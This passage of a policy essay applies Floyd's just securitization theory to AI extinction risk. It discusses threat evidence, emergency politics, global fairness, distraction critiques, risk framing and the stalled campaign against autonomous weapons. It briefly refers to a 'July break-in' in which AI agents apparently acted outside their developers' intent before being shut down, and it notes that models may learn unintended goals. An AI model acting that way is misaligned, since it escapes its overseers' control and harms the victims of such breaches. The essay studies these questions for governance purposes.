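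Once officials have begun to act, they must meet three more conditions: aim only at the threat, choose the least harmful measures that work, and respect certain human rights. A cap on very large training runs meets these conditions fairly well because it affects only a handful of companies, while searching everybody's computers for AI models would meet them poorly.

Floyd also says that officials must end an emergency once they have neutralized the threat, or immediately if they should never have started it. They should ideally announce the end in public, and they should repair enough of the damage that the emergency does not return. This rule is hard to apply to AI because people will not forget how to build it, so a cap could last indefinitely while its supporters kept calling it temporary. One remedy would be to let the cap expire every few years unless governments renewed it, and to let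 developers show that they had learned to control the systems it covers.

### Whether a prediction can count as a real threat

No AI system has yet endangered the survival of humanity. The warnings are about systems that nobody has built, so a skeptic can say that the threat isn't real and that the claim therefore fails the first condition of Floyd's test.

Floyd's standard is less strict than that. She counts a threat as real if the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe in it. Complete knowledge comes only in hindsight, if at all, so a government that waited for it could act only after the event. She points out that governments plan infrastructure years ahead using population projections. *Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd, 2019), a chapter of her book, treats securitizing before a threat has arrived as a separate problem, but her standard does not rule out a claim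 merely because it is a prediction.

Such a claim does have to rest on evidence that comes close to the facts, and that evidence is harder to provide for AI than for her other examples. One of them is an asteroid on course for Earth, which astronomers can see. They can also calculate its path and check each other's arithmetic. Climate scientists have measured the warming and understand the physics. There is no comparable calculation showing that today's AI would lead to extinction. The July break-in showed parts of the feared mechanism, but OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The evidence does not settle whether more capable systems would have goals their developers never intended, or whether people could still stop them.

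Floyd's summary gives no number for "sufficiently high", so it does not settle whether the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent would be enough. Whether 5 percent seems high enough to act on depends on the setting. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing, but a court would not convict someone who was only 5 percent likely to be guilty. Emergency measures resemble both cases because they protect some people by imposing on others.

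In the master's thesis *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) objects that Floyd underrates this kind of uncertainty. Judging a threat requires knowing what the other side can do and what it intends, and states are often wrong about both. An AI's capabilities are somewhat easier to judge than a foreign army's, because developers can test their own models. Its intentions may be harder to judge, since no one can yet check exactly which goals a model has learned.

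Floyd remarks, in replying to critics, that greater harm needs a higher threshold of justification. The same idea could apply to evidence, so that more harmful measures against AI would need stronger evidence of a threat. A single yes-or-no verdict on whether the threat is real therefore seems to be the wrong thing to ask for. The present evidence is probably good enough to justify making developers prove that a system is safe before they train it, and letting inspectors check, but it is not nearly good enough to justify bombing a data center.

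Passing the test would permit governments to act but not oblige them to. Floyd thinks they have a duty to securitize only after they have tried ordinary measures at least once and seen them fail. Few governments have tried binding rules for the most advanced AI, so on her view most are not yet obliged to do anything exceptional.

Loss of control over AI is a threat that developers do not intend. Floyd divides such threats into those people cause without realizing it and those they cause by neglecting a harm they could foresee. Developers who signed the 2023 extinction statement can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk. But in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), Floyd notes that people who foresee the harm they are causing could still be persuaded to stop, which is a reason to give ordinary measures time.

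Trying the mild remedy first is good advice when failure is survivable. If the first serious failure to control a superintelligent system killed everyone, there would be no chance to try a stronger remedy. Floyd allows an exception for cases like this. A government under missile attack need not try diplomacy first, because it already has sufficient evidence that diplomacy would come too late. Whether AI qualifies for this exception depends on how good the evidence is.

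### What emergencies do to politics

Ole Wæver, who helped found securitization theory, thinks that treating something as a matter of survival always does political damage. Floyd quotes his list of inevitable effects, which includes "the narrowing of choice" and more power for a smaller elite. He therefore prefers desecuritization. In a secret government project to build superintelligence, for example, officials could classify the safety tests, and an engineer who thought the system was dangerous might go to prison for saying so. The public learned about the July break-in only because a victim disclosed it and outside investigators published what they found.

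Floyd calls a general preference for ordinary politics "impractical in the face of real threats". Wæver's method is to ask people why they call something a security issue and what follows from doing so. Floyd replies that most of them do so because they believe the threat is real, and that the question gives them no reason to change their minds. She thinks the Covid-19 pandemic has cast doubt on the view that ordinary politics is always morally better.

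The criminologist Ian Loader compares securitization to a moral panic and expects that frightened officials will have no time for a list of ethical criteria. Floyd answers that even in the pandemic, a fortnight passed in Britain between Boris Johnson's first instruction to people with symptoms to stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. Governments have been discussing extinction from AI for more than three years, so lack of time would be a poor reason to ignore the criteria.

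The worry about how emergencies end is harder to answer. Fiona de Londras, a law professor, studies the counterterrorism system that developed around the United Nations after 2001. According to Floyd, she argues that so many institutions now depend on counterterrorism budgets that they need the threat to continue. An AI inspectorate would also have staff, a budget and a reason to find danger. Wæver's objection is therefore a good argument for expiry dates and open records. It is a stronger objection to a secret national project than to a published treaty, since a treaty would restrain governments as well as companies.

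### Who gets to speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry worry instead that people who claim to act for humanity may be acting for the powerful. Describing humanity as one endangered species obscures large differences in how much people contribute to the risk and how exposed they are to it. Whoever defines humanity's interest also tends to choose how to protect it. Hobson and Corry fear "a global security elite" working within the existing international hierarchy, and they recall how much violence people have committed in the name of civilization. They also doubt Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same when protecting a planet instead of a state. That logic developed in national institutions, which may keep their old habits when they try to protect the planet.

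They point to Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which considers what it would take to stop a technology that lets a few people destroy civilization. They think its argument leads toward global surveillance and policing people before they have done anything. Floyd's conditions on conduct would rule out much of this if they were enforced.

The same concern is more immediate for states outside the AI race. Someone has to decide which models are too dangerous to build, and most of the experts who could do so work in the few countries that already build advanced AI. A badly drawn limit would keep those countries ahead, much as the non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep the nuclear weapons it denied to everyone else. Of the groups consulted before the 2026 UN meeting, only governments put building their own AI capacity first, and this concern may help explain why.

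None of this shows that the danger is imaginary. Uncontrolled AI would also endanger countries that have no AI companies. People in those countries may even have the most to gain from restraint, because they share the risk of the race but will get little of the winner's gains. The objection matters more for who writes the rules and whom the rules bind first. Suspicion that limits are a way of keeping poor countries down would be justified if the limits exempted the leading American and Chinese developers, but hard to support if they applied to those developers first.

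Consent is also a problem. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitization in the EU*, asks whether states that securitize an issue together need unanimity or only a majority. For AI, unanimity would give every government a veto. Fairness would favor giving many states a say, but a majority decision would achieve little if the United States or China objected.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

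Critics such as Bareis and colleagues say that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

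People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but their worry about immediate harms did not fall. Participants in general were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, so the headlines had not displaced concern about the problems that critics want people to notice.

This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, which do have limited time. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on biased hiring software. Survey participants also saw only a few headlines, far less than people see in three years of news coverage. The critics could still be right about institutions, but they would need evidence such as a count of the bills and hearings that talk of extinction had displaced.

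### AI as a risk to manage

Governments might avoid many of these objections by never declaring an emergency. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells recommend something close to this in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, the study of twenty-five speech acts, all from the United States. Describing AI as a threat makes secrecy and unconstrained action seem justified, while describing it as a risk supports keeping a margin of safety and changing the conditions that could lead to harm. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which officials trade safety off against other things people want.

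Their coding of the texts offers some support for the distinction. References to catastrophe appeared with regulation 19 times and never with militarization. References to an adversary appeared with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. But scientists wrote many of the passages on catastrophe and security bodies wrote many of those on adversaries, so the pattern may reflect the writers' jobs more than the effects of their words.

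Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to describe AI as a risk rather than a threat, and eventually to handle it through ordinary policymaking. They think this would be easier to sustain and would leave more room for agreement between rivals. They acknowledge that the language of risk can also do harm, by making insecurity feel permanent and leading people to monitor their own behavior. Hobson and Corry go further, because a risk can lie almost anywhere, unlike a threat, which has a definite source. A government that tries to manage every condition that might someday produce a catastrophe may therefore intrude on more of life than one that fights a single enemy.

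Some of the leading proposals don't need securitization. Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug and aircraft makers have long had duties of this kind. The same goes for incident reporting, and for the licenses and compulsory insurance that Yoshua Bengio proposed to the Security Council. A legislature can pass such rules after the usual debate, as California did with its reporting law. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think securitization would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability.

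A measure that is ordinary within a country can be exceptional between countries. Airlines routinely report accidents to their regulator, but it is not routine for a state to tell a rival government about an accident. Licensing is also an ordinary measure only while regulators grant most applications. If they had to refuse a license to the country's leading developer while a foreign competitor went ahead, ministers would want a much stronger reason than those that usually justify product safety rules.

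Risk management is also limited because it relies on learning from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next aircraft. This approach works for AI systems that leak data, give bad medical advice or break into a company's servers, but it would not work for an accident that left people unable to make corrections. Governments can therefore treat most dangers from AI as risks to manage, and should probably start there, but the method is least suited to the worst case.

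### Whether alarm backfires

A claim to protect humanity from AI could be justified and still be a bad way to get results. The longest test so far involves autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human approving each strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 to seek a preemptive ban on them. It grew to almost two hundred organizations and won the support of more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates, but ten years after it formed there was still no treaty.

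Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, blame the lack of a treaty banning autonomous weapons on what they call over-securitization. Earlier campaigns to stigmatize landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers each led to a treaty in much less than a decade. Those weapons were easy to describe, whereas autonomous weapons are hard to separate from systems that armies have used for years, such as missile defense batteries that fire by themselves under preset rules, or Israel's Harpy drone, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. To rouse the public, campaigners reduced this complexity to the phrase "killer robots". The phrase attracted supporters and deepened their fear, but it also reminded people of *The Terminator* and made the case easier for governments to dismiss. Solovyeva and Hynek don't oppose a ban, but they suggest a more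 expert debate that aims for a minimum that everyone can accept.

The comparison with earlier bans leaves out the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, so stigma produced treaties that don't bind the largest militaries. All three accepted the ban on blinding lasers, which none of them relied on. The weapons' military value explains these choices at least as well as the campaigners' wording does, and it also explains the ban on biological weapons.

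At talks in Geneva on November 21, 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating actual rules but failed. The talks run by consensus, so any one state could have blocked the result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. The campaign against these weapons called it "watered-down". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) is more hopeful, but also reports that most states wanted a binding agreement and that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.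 Washington had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

This record gives only weak support to the idea that alarm backfires. Thirteen years of it did not make governments abandon the talks, and most of them came to favor a treaty. The Geneva talks also became roughly the modest, consensual process that Solovyeva and Hynek recommended, while the campaign was still talking about killer robots. Nobody can say whether a quieter campaign would have achieved this sooner. But the alarm plainly failed to change the minds of states that want the weapons.

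Solovyeva and Hynek's point about definitions still applies to loss of control, which is even easier to confuse with a film plot. A campaigner who warns of "rogue superintelligence" may reach more people than one who describes a specific behavior, but diplomats then have to work out what a treaty would forbid.
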